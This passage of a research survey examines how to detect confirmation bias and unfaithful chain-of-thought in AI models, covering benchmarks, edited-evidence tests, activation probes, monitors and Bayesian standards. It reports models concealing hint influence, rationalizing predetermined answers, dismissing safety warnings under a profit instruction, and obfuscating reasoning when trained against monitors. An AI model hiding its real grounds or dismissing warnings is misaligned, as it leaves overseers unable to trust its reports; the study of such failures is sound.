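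Random error in the judge's reading of the starting belief pushes the slope down. If the judge happens to read a belief as too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen back. Suppose that true starting beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is independent from one reading to the next. A perfect Bayesian would then have an expected slope of

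−0.05² / (0.20² + 0.05²) ≈ −0.06.

An error of this size would hide a real entrenchment of about 0.06, so the true scores may be higher than the published ones. Researchers could remove most of this effect by taking two independent readings of the starting belief and using one to predict the change and the other to calculate it.

Cautious openings have the opposite effect. Many models begin with "this is a difficult question" and state their view plainly only at the end. Suppose a model's real belief is p and never changes, but its opening shows only a fraction k of the distance between p and 50%:

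b = 0.5 + k(p − 0.5).

If the end of the trace shows p in full, the slope is 1/k − 1. When k is 0.91, so that the opening sounds only 9% closer to the middle than the model's real view, the slope is about 0.10, the average for ChangeMyView, even though the model hasn't ignored any evidence. The published scores are per step, so the caution would have to fade gradually through the trace to produce this slope, but many answers are written that way.

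The judge also receives all the steps at once and fills in every belief in a single reply. The prompt limits it to the text up to each point. If the ending still influences how it reads an early step, the early belief will partly predict the later change, and even a fair reasoner will get a positive slope. Scoring each step in a separate call would prevent this.

A positive score is therefore good evidence that the text shifts a reader's view in a predictable direction, and weaker evidence that the model mishandled the information it had. It also provides little evidence about how models treat new facts, because the only new material in the step-by-step runs, once the models began to reason, was their own arguments.

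### Updates with a known right answer

Researchers can avoid using a judge by writing problems for which a program computes the correct update. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) does this with rules that allow exceptions. A model might be told that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, and then that this Zibber is an exception. After each new fact, the model is asked whether the conclusion still follows and has to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". The invented names keep it from answering from memory. The main set contains 900 conversations and 18,390 scored questions.

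The comparison uses only moments when the model has just answered "yes". The next fact supports that conclusion in some cases and defeats it in others. The bias gap is the model's accuracy after supporting facts minus its accuracy after defeating ones. The researchers tested nine models, one of them both with and without its thinking mode, on chains of general rules and on hierarchies of classes. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations they could test.

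It varied a lot in size. On chains of rules, some of the results were:

| Model | Correct after supporting facts | Correct after defeating facts | Bias gap | Gap with the questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 | not run |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 | not run |
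| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.01 | 0.26 |

The last column comes from a check on the order of the questions. On these problems, the model also had to label each new fact as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. Normally the yes-or-no question came first. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models, Gemma-4-MoE, which had seemed free of bias, showed a clear gap.

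Thinking mode nearly removed the gap for Qwen3-32B, but the researchers did not rerun the model in that mode with the questions reversed, so nobody knows whether its result would hold up better than Gemma's did. Thinking before answering evidently doesn't remove the gap in every model, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and had a large gap on chains of rules, though almost none on hierarchies.

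Answers to the question about strengthening or weakening also show why a trace can mislead a judge. GPT-5-mini correctly said that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion 95% of the time, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20% of the time. A rubric that credits a model for acknowledging contrary evidence would pass most of these cases. Still, the researchers doubt that such labels always reflect what a model understood when it answered. When Gemma-4-31B had to give the label before the yes-or-no answer, it labelled only 26% of the defeating facts correctly, down from 97%, so its earlier labels probably depended on having just worked through the yes-or-no question.

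The bias gap can also arise without a preference for one's own belief. After a supporting fact, the right answer is the one the model has just given, so a model that simply repeats itself will do well there and badly after a defeating fact. A general tendency to say "yes" would produce the same gap, since every comparison starts from "yes". To separate these explanations, the researchers would also need cases in which the model has said "no" and a new fact restores the conclusion. The study does show that many models fail to give up a conclusion when they should. Unlike the silver agent, these models can't be excused on the grounds of a weak sample, because the rules leave no room for one.

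### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Real data are harder to control, because an agent may know the answer before it opens a file. Zhang and Li therefore made several edited versions of the data for each of 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They shuffled and renamed the entries in one version but kept the evidence, removed the evidence for the right answer in a second, and altered the data to support a different option in a third. They chose in advance a statistic to decide each question, then recalculated it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. The agents ran on five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

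The three Claude models got 95% of the available credit with the original data and 83% with no data. The agents still got 77% after the researchers withdrew the evidence. When the researchers reversed the evidence, 61% of runs followed the new evidence and 30% kept the old answer. Shuffling and renaming changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so chance doesn't explain these results.

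One question was which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The answer is PECAM1. When the researchers deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. In 35% of the Claude runs with withdrawn evidence, the model stated that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs it still gave the original answer.

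After withdrawal, an agent can reach PECAM1 by elimination rather than through confirmation bias, because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types and the format forced it to choose one. When the researchers offered "the provided data are insufficient" as an option, the credit for the old answer fell by more than half. Reversal is the better test of bias, because the data then favour another option. A biologist might still distrust a file in which a muscle gene marks blood vessels, but most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%).

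To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The evidence was the same, but the agents could no longer recognise the genes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but their prior knowledge of the genes had often stopped them from accepting its result.

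The researchers also used the paired runs to classify individual answers. They counted a correct answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent also reacted to the withdrawal and followed the reversal. Counting only grounded answers lowered accuracy from 95% to 41%. On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs gave the right answer on the original data, but only three of those answers, all from Claude Haiku 4.5, were grounded. Haiku was the least accurate model overall but had the highest share of grounded answers, at 56%. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that anything was missing. When the researchers required agents to say explicitly that data was missing, every agent's share of grounded answers fell to between 17% and 28%.

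They then gave the individual traces to a judge, together with the original answer key, as an ordinary benchmark would. The judge usually scored runs that followed the reversed evidence lower than runs that didn't. The runs that followed it won only 12% of comparisons, counting ties as half. After the researchers told the judge that matching the key wasn't enough, the figure rose to 83%. The traces therefore contained some of the information the judge needed, but without the edited data nobody would have known that its first scores were backwards.

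### Comparing how agents search

Comparing runs can also detect one-sided search. The models that Jhaveri and colleagues studied mostly tested numbers that fitted their current guess, and the researchers tried two prompts to change that. In one, they told the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite. In the other, they asked it to look for two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, so that each result counted for one rule or the other and none was simply a "no".

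The paper reports that these prompts raised the rate of discovering the rule from 42% to 56%, which is the average for the six models in thinking mode. Across all eleven models, the published results average 32% without the prompts and 39% with them. For the five models without thinking, the first prompt raised the rate from 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%.

The share of tests that conflicted with the guess rose in 18 of 22 comparisons, so the prompts usually changed the search as intended. But a better search doesn't fully explain the gains. With the first prompt, QwQ-32B found the rule in 59% of games instead of 50%, although its ratio of conflicting to agreeing tests rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. Qwen3-32B is also in *DERELAB*, and thinking had different effects on it in the two studies. Thinking nearly removed its resistance to contrary facts that someone else supplied,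 but made it more one-sided when it had to choose its own tests.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* examines which stages of a search cognitive biases affect. The researchers used a program to generate small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so they knew which documents supported the right answer. In the test for confirmation bias, each agent answered the same question either with no suggestion or after a user had proposed a wrong answer. The researchers recorded whether any document contradicting the wrong answer appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened one, and what it answered.

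The wrong suggestion reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points, and the share of trials in which contrary documents appeared in its search results fell by 55.5 points. Luna mostly failed to find the evidence. GLM-5 lost 21.2 points of accuracy, but contrary documents appeared as often as before, so its errors arose later, when it decided what to open or what to believe. From their answers alone, the two models would seem to have the same problem to different degrees. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy. Because the suggestion came from a user, some of the effect may be deference to the user.

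Another test in the same study changed only whether the document supporting the wrong answer appeared first or second in the results. When it came first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the correct document, but adopted it in 43% of the trials in which it left that document unopened. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the correct document. The agents chose which documents to open, so these groups may differ in other ways, but Opus 5 seems to have ignored evidence, while MiniMax M2.5 seems to have discounted it. Getting an agent to read more therefore doesn't always help, and some instructions that made agents open contrary documents more often lowered their accuracy.

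The study used the judge only to grade final answers, a task on which its accuracy on known cases was almost perfect. The program's labels identified the contrary documents. When the judge's grade differed from the result of a simple name-matching program, or when the judge classified the agent as having made no choice, a second judge from a different family than the agent's model gave the final grade.

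Outside such artificial collections, nobody knows in advance what a fair search would have found. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate this for research agents that read a few documents from a fixed pool. Each document has a score from −1 to 1 for how strongly it supports one side, and they try to estimate the average score of the whole pool from the documents the agent opened.

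Suppose half of a pool supports a claim and half opposes it, with scores of 1 and −1, and the agent is three times as likely to open a supporting document. It opens three supporting documents and one opposing one, which average 0.5. If the opposing document counts three times, to make up for its lower chance of being opened, the average is zero, as it is for the whole pool. The full method also predicts the scores of unread documents and corrects the prediction with the errors it made on those the agent read:

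estimate = m̄ + (1/K) Σ (Y − m) / (N p s).

Here m is the predicted score of an opened document, Y is its actual score, and m̄ is the average prediction over all N documents. p is the probability that the agent would choose the document, s is the probability that the search would last that long, and K is the maximum number of rounds. With only a few documents, this estimate varies widely, so the researchers apply only part of the correction.

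On 200 medical review questions, the final method came 9.2% closer to the true average than the plain average of the documents read. It also reduced the difference between searches that listed supporting documents first and those that listed opposing ones first by 39.4%. On a public research agent, the corresponding figures were 60.1% and 87.2%, but that test covered only 36 tasks. Without the damping, the correction did slightly worse on the medical questions than no correction.

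Xiao and colleagues also prove that a successful correction can't measure how much a search strategy distorted the evidence. If the correction recovers the pool's true average under every strategy, two strategies will get the same corrected result on average, however different the documents the agents read. Measuring the distortion requires running both strategies on the same pool and comparing the uncorrected averages. Even then, the search engine's ranking may have skewed the selection, rather than the agent's beliefs. The correction also requires a record of how likely the agent was to choose each document, which ordinary traces don't contain.

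### From many runs to one trace

All of these comparisons need repeated runs or prepared materials. Of the 193 single-cell questions in the benchmark that Zhang and Li used, a simple statistic could decide only 22, and they dropped four of those because the data didn't support the official answer. They edited and checked the rest by hand, and their study took 2,944 runs. *DERELAB* and the search study avoid this work by generating their problems, but invented words and 18-word documents don't closely resemble a real investigation.

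The Martingale Score needs no special materials, but it needs many updates. Its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the belief changes divided by the product of the standard deviation of the starting beliefs and the square root of the number of updates. If those standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.20 respectively, a sample of 100 independent updates gives a standard error of 0.05, which is too large to detect most of the published scores. Detecting a slope of 0.05 would take about 400 independent updates. Steps from the same trace aren't independent, so more would be needed in practice.

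Most of the methods also measure a model's general tendency rather than bias in a particular trace. If a company wants to know whether an agent dismissed a warning while writing last week's safety report, a positive slope over hundreds of other questions only makes that more likely. It doesn't show whether the reasoning behind that report went wrong, or where. Editing the evidence comes closest to giving an answer, if the company still has the data and can run the agent again with the warning removed or reversed. If the report's conclusion stays the same every time, the warning probably had no influence on it, but the new runs alone can't show whether the agent ignored the warning or had other evidence strong enough to outweigh it.

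## The case for looking beyond the written reasoning

A model can write a fair-looking argument for an answer it chose for another reason. Suppose a user tells an agent that an expert thinks a sample contains silver, and the agent goes along with the expert. Its trace may still report that the expected precipitate did not form, discuss dilution, compare silver with two other metals and settle on silver, without mentioning the expert. The trace would have nearly every sign of careful reasoning that a judge checks for, even though no test result could have changed the answer.

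A trace can also make the reasoning look worse than it was. Another agent writes "probably too dilute, going with silver" and stops, and a judge marks this as an untested excuse. But the agent may have learned from earlier samples that this bench's samples are usually weak, and its confidence may have dropped by the right amount without the text showing it.

This view holds even if most traces are accurate, as long as some differ from the real grounds for the answer and a reader can't tell which ones. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which compares models' beliefs with their written reasoning, notes that it is still difficult to predict when a trace will be unfaithful.

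### Faithfulness and how researchers test it

A trace is faithful if it accurately reports the factors that influenced the answer. Nobody has a full list of those factors, so researchers introduce one themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the cue.

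Researchers have used this method for several years. As *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models followed suggested answers without mentioning them. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. They found that answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

Models trained to reason at length more often acknowledge the cues that influence them. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Young reports that later that year Chen and colleagues, using six kinds of hint, found rates of only 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the two R1 results suggests that the rate depends heavily on the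 cues and the scoring.

Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose traces acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a professor's suggestion 53.9% of the time, but acknowledged consistency hints, which point to an earlier answer, only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate of the six. Consistency hints are also the closest to confirmation bias, because the model ends up defending an answer that already seems settled.

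Researchers usually need a judge to decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint, and that judge may also fail to report what influenced its verdict. Young used a keyword search followed by a panel of three judge models, with a fourth as a check. When he classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the professor's hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (kappa = 0.06). Faithfulness rates therefore contain measurement error and can't serve as a fixed standard for checking other judges.

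### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

Many reasoning models produce a long reasoning text and a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "previously". The search covered 10,506 runs in which the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested.

| Where the words appeared | Share of runs |
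|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A judge given only the answer would miss any mention of the hint in more than half of these runs. GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, since words mentioning the hint appeared in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers.

But a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. It can write "the professor says B, but let me check" and then produce an independent-looking argument for B. For the professor's hints, the words appeared in nearly 98% of runs, whereas the judge model in Young's other study classified only 53.9% of traces as acknowledging the hint. Some of the words, such as "pattern" and "evaluation", also appear for unrelated reasons.

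The 11.8% is equally hard to interpret, because Young counted every run in which the model chose the wrong option suggested by the hint, even if it would have chosen that option without the hint. In such cases, the hint had no influence for the model to report.

### Measuring a belief before the model reasons

A researcher needs to know what the model believed at the start to tell whether a trace favours that belief. The Martingale Score takes the starting belief from a judge, but a researcher can also get it from the model by having the model answer without reasoning.

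Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with three small models on multiple-choice questions. They looked at how probable the model found the words of each option straight after the question, and rescaled these values so that they added up to one. They measured the strength of the belief by its normalised entropy,

H = −(1 / log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

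where pᵢ is the probability of option i and n is the number of options. H is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it finds all options equally likely. A model that puts 90% on one of five options and divides the rest evenly has an H of about 0.29, which counts as a fairly strong belief.

They then split the process into two stages:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R).

A prior belief can affect both the reasoning a model writes and the answer it picks afterwards. To separate these effects, four larger models read each piece of reasoning and voted on which option it supported. If that option matches the answer the model gave without reasoning, the reasoning supports the prior belief. If the model's final answer differs from that option, the model did not follow its own reasoning.

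The main analysis covered Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model's prior belief was strong, it wrote less, gave fewer reasons against the other options, and more often supported its initial answer. The reasoning also seemed to have less effect on its final choice. Writing out its reasoning lowered its accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%.

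Confirmation bias could explain these correlations, but so could easy questions. A model that correctly knows the answer needs little reasoning and should end with the answer it started with. The other two models also gained 4 and 14 points from reasoning on the commonsense questions, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the models' weaker prior beliefs.

A further experiment by Wan and colleagues gives better evidence. They had one model read another model's reasoning for an option that differed from the reader's own direct answer. The reader followed the reasoning in 38% to 51% of cases when its prior belief was strong and in 57% to 83% when it was weak, depending on the models and questions. A judge that saw only the text couldn't have predicted this difference, because it came from the reader's beliefs. But the researchers measured agreement with the reasoning rather than correctness,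 so some readers may have been right not to follow the reasoning.

This method needs the model's probabilities and a short list of possible answers. It also assumes that the quick answer reflects the model's belief when it starts to reason.

### First guesses and long traces

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, estimated a model's first guess by closing its thinking section before it had written any reasoning and forcing an immediate answer. They repeated this 64 times per question with varied prompts, then measured how far these guesses were from the answer the model gave after full reasoning.

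The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models on letter counting, logic puzzles and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the published comparisons for three of these question sets, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions on which the guesses were further from the final answer. A closer analysis suggests that this wasn't simply because those questions were harder. The models took about as long to reach their first worked-out answer whether the guesses were near or far, and most of the extra text came afterwards, as they rechecked their work.

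The researchers ran two experiments on the smallest model to test whether the guess caused the extra checking. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had worked out an answer. This shortened the rest of the reasoning by 31% to 54%, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. In the other, they trained the model on statements that gave wrong answers to particular letter-counting questions, then asked it those questions. Its outputs averaged 455 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 355 after training on wrong statements about other questions. Training on the right answers instead shortened outputs from 601 tokens to 412.

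Dang and colleagues studied wasted effort rather than discounted evidence, but their result affects how a judge should interpret repeated checking. The models checked more when the result disagreed with their first guess, so the checking was one-sided, even though a trace full of "wait" and "let me check again" may look open-minded.

Whether that is unreasonable depends on how often the guesses are right. DeepSeek-R1's guesses alone were right on 56% of the letter-counting questions in Chinese, so a conflict with the guess was some reason to look again. On AIME 2024 the guesses were right only 3% of the time, which makes them a poor reason to doubt a worked solution.

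### Detecting a decision from activations

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these activations, such as which answer the model will give.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that could predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers steered the activations in the direction the probe had found, the model changed its answer. When they steered it towards a wrong answer, it sometimes made up facts to support that answer, and sometimes gave true facts from which the answer didn't follow. Often it did both. A judge that checks only whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts would miss the made-up facts.

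Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes specifically to detect motivated reasoning, in which a model builds a case for an answer that something else has already determined. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with three kinds of hint:

| Hint | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A remark that an expert indicates a certain answer |
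| Consistency | An earlier reply, in the model's own name, that already gives the answer |
| Metadata | A markup tag that labels one option as the correct choice |

Each model answered every question without a hint and then with a hint towards each option in turn. The researchers called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it chose that option with and without the hint, and resistant if it kept a different answer. Resistant responses are easy to recognise because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned responses are difficult to tell apart because both end with the hinted option.

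For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers removed traces that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small model that was given the full trace and the hint. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motivated case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen aligned one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

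Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the whole trace. After the reasoning, they did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 for probes on a different task, picking out the motivated cases from all the others before the reasoning began.

Mirtaheri and Belkin report no results for a stronger judge, so they show only that probes can beat one small judge, GPT-5-nano. The comparison also favoured the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same model, question set and kind of hint. GPT-5-nano had only its instructions, and the researchers had removed many of the traces that would have been easiest for it to judge.

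The probes may also have relied on something other than motivation. Because the hints covered every option, in many aligned cases the hint must have pointed to the right answer, which the model would have given anyway. A probe could separate these from motivated cases by detecting whether the model favored the hinted answer from the start. A strong judge could use a similar shortcut by working out the answer on its own. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes use.

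They also found that a different probe could recover the hinted option at the end of the trace in Qwen and Gemma with over 86% accuracy, although the text never mentioned the hint. But the probe could do this even when the model had rejected the hint. Information about the hint remained inside the model in both cases, so its presence alone didn't show whether the hint had determined the answer.

Nobody has yet shown that these probes would detect an agent that discounts a failed chemistry test. The study covers short multiple-choice questions with planted hints, and the method requires access to the model's activations.

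### Scoring with the trace hidden

A simpler check is to have a judge score a response twice, first with its trace and then without it, and compare the labels. This trace-blind rescoring shows how much the judge's label depends on the trace.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) used it in a study of eight models acting as assistants at a fictional manufacturer. Each model read a document with a possible safety problem, such as a rise in workplace accidents, along with a reassuring explanation from an internal expert. Some prompts also told the model that its main aim was to maximise profit. Three judges labelled each response conservative, neutral or permissive, depending on how it dealt with the warning.

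The profit instruction raised the share of permissive responses by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to inform the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. When the judges rescored all 3,600 responses without the traces, 94% of the labels stayed the same, and the increase in permissive responses was 6.7 points instead of 6.8.

This is good evidence that the traces didn't create the effect by swaying the judges. It is much weaker evidence about whether the traces were faithful or useful, because the judges graded what the model recommended, not how it had handled the evidence. The judges also still saw some written reasoning with the traces hidden, since each response included a short rationale for its findings. Without a second scoring of the full responses, nobody can tell how many of the roughly 216 changed labels came from hiding the traces rather than from ordinary variation between scorings.

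For a rubric about how a model handles evidence, 94% agreement between scores given with and without the reasoning trace would be a bad sign, because the judge would probably be grading the answer rather than the reasoning.

The traces in this study did add information that the recommendations lacked. A separate classifier found that models acknowledged the risk in over 99% of traces, with or without the profit instruction. With the instruction, the share that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. The models had evidently registered the warning, so the permissive responses came from how they weighed it. Those financial arguments may not be what changed the models' responses, but the comparison between prompts shows that the instruction did change them.

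Hiding the reasoning trace can also improve a judge's verdict, because a persuasive trace can lead the judge to miss a fault that is visible from the answer alone.

### How much of the reasoning is available

All of these checks depend on what the developer releases. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw reasoning and record its activations, which is why much of the evidence above comes from such models. Developers of commercial models usually give outsiders no access to activations, and some return a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text.

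So writes that all eight models in the profit study, which included o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, provide full reasoning traces through their APIs. That is doubtful for at least o4-mini, because OpenAI has offered only summaries of that model's reasoning. None of these studies shows how much raw reasoning the leading commercial models of late 2026 return.

A judge that looks for omissions can be misled if it reads a summary instead of the full reasoning trace. If the summary leaves out the sentence in which an agent noticed the missing precipitate, the judge will wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it. A summary can also make a confused trace look orderly.

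### Training models on trace scores

If a judge can score how well a trace handles evidence, a developer could train a model to get higher scores. This proposal has some support from work in mathematics by Lightman and colleagues, cited by Young, which found that feedback on each step of a solution worked better than feedback on the final answer. But the right weight for a missing precipitate depends on how strong the samples are, whereas a step in a proof is usually right or wrong.

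Training on answers alone doesn't ensure faithful traces either. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found models learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Chua and Evans found evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses during training, makes responses less faithful.

The main objection to training on trace scores is that the model may learn to write whatever scores well. If the rubric rewards a trace for mentioning contrary evidence and giving a reason to discount it, the model can earn the reward by adding two sentences to a decision it would have made anyway. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) warns that directly rewarding trustworthy-looking reasoning can lead to obfuscation while the underlying behaviour continues. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to reward models based on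 a monitor's judgments sometimes brought gains that were small or specific to that monitor. Both papers concern monitoring misbehaviour in general, but a model trained to look fair-minded would have the same incentive to obfuscate.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* examines a training signal that needs no judge. The signal rewards mutual information between the trace and the output, which is roughly how much reading the trace helps predict the output. This may make traces more informative about what a model will do, but not necessarily fairer, because a completely one-sided argument for silver predicts the answer "silver" very well.

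A developer who did train on trace scores could hold out other tests, such as Zhang and Li's edited datasets. If the judge scored the trained model higher but the model followed reversed evidence no more often than before, it would have learned to write better traces without using evidence any better.

### Why an incomplete trace can still be evidence

Supporters of trace scoring can accept most of these findings. A trace that leaves out some causes of an answer can still contain an obvious error, such as the contradiction in the isopropyl ester trace. Most of the hint experiments use single questions without tools, so they don't cast doubt on the tool results in an agent's trace. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation.

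An imperfect judge can still be useful. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one trace in five is biased, and the judge flags 60% of the biased traces and 20% of the others. A flag then raises the probability of bias from 20% to 43%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 11%. This would help someone decide which runs to repeat with edited evidence, but it wouldn't be enough to establish whether a particular trace is biased. To measure the judge's real rates, researchers need cases where they know, independently of the trace, whether the model was biased.

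Judges would still need evidence beyond the written reasoning even if that reasoning were more faithful. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* notes that a trace may accurately report distorted reasoning and still persuade a monitor that the response is safe. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds that a monitor can fail because the task is too hard for it, even when the model's activations strongly reflect the written reasoning. In its security experiment, a jury of language models fell short even with the reference answer. Domain experts or judges with software tools might have done better, so the paper recommends that researchers report how well a specified kind of monitor performs against a stated baseline on held-out cases.

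## When setting evidence aside is justified

A judge that labels evidence "discounted" needs a standard for how much that evidence should have counted, and Bayes' rule is the usual way to calculate it.

Suppose the chloride test is less reliable than in the earlier silver example. The agent again starts out 80% confident in silver. When the reagent is sound, the solution stays clear with probability 0.2 if the sample contains silver and 0.6 if it doesn't. A clear solution should then lower the agent's confidence to

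(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the reagent is contaminated, in which case the solution stays clear with probability 0.4 whatever the sample contains. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability of a clear solution is 0.3 with silver and 0.5 without, and confidence should fall only to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71.

The agent should also trust the reagent less. The agent expected a precipitate but saw a clear solution, which is more probable with a contaminated reagent (0.40) than with a sound one (0.28). The probability that the reagent is sound therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.41.

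Both updates are rational. One agent ends at 71% and the other at 57% because they started with different beliefs about the reagent, not because one is more attached to silver. The size of the change alone therefore doesn't show bias, but it implies an assumption about the test that a reader can check. An agent that drops only to 79% has in effect assumed a 94% chance of contamination, and the trace may contain nothing to support that.

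### Biased assimilation

Psychologists have argued for decades about when people are right to discount evidence. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers showed 48 undergraduates, some for and some against capital punishment, two made-up studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. As they had predicted, each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. Both sides also reported becoming more sure of their original view.

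The researchers thought it reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts a well-founded belief, just as it is reasonable to doubt a report of a herbal cure for cancer. They therefore didn't object to the uneven ratings in themselves, but they did object to the students marking down a study because of their belief and then using the result to strengthen that same belief. The silver agent would do the same if it blamed the clear solution on the reagent because silver seemed likely, and then treated the failed test as further evidence for silver.

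Later work supports the finding of uneven ratings more clearly than the finding of strengthened beliefs. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation across four studies, but the polarisation they describe on capital punishment was in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that people did shift from moderate to more extreme views, but infrequently. Some apparent polarisation came from people who started neutral and moved to a moderate position.

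### How mixed evidence can strengthen a belief

It can be rational even to become more confident after seeing mixed evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows this with an example about two doctors. A patient has one of four diseases. L1 and L2 belong to one class, Y1 and Y2 to another, and the treatment depends only on the class. The test result is the right disease 70% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 10% of the time.

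Dr. A starts with 40% on Y1, 25% on Y2, 30% on L2 and 5% on L1, for a total of 65% on the Y class. One test then indicates L1 and another indicates Y1. They can't both be right, and Dr. A initially considered Y1 eight times as likely as L1, so the L1 result is probably spurious. By Bayes' rule, Dr. A's confidence in the Y class should rise to 82%. Dr. B, who starts with the opposite probabilities, should go from 65% to 82% on the L class after the same two results.

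Both doctors applied the same error rates to both tests. Dr. A's reasoning would still look like confirmation bias to a judge, because Dr. A dismissed a contrary result and became more confident.

The same result can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions only when something besides the hypothesis affects what the result means, and the two people have different beliefs about it. In the example, that other factor is the particular disease. Jern and colleagues also tried random probabilities in three kinds of problem where opposite movement is possible, and the two reasoners moved further apart in 5% to 12% of trials.

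Jern and colleagues applied the same idea to the death penalty experiment. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks most experts disagree and that studies are unreliable when the experts are wrong. With the probabilities they chose, reading one study on each side should raise the supporter's confidence to about 88%. They claim only that the experiment can't rule out that the students reasoned this way. Supporters who read the favourable study first became slightly more convinced after reading the unfavourable one, which doesn't fit this explanation, but the original paper doesn't report enough to show whether this was chance.

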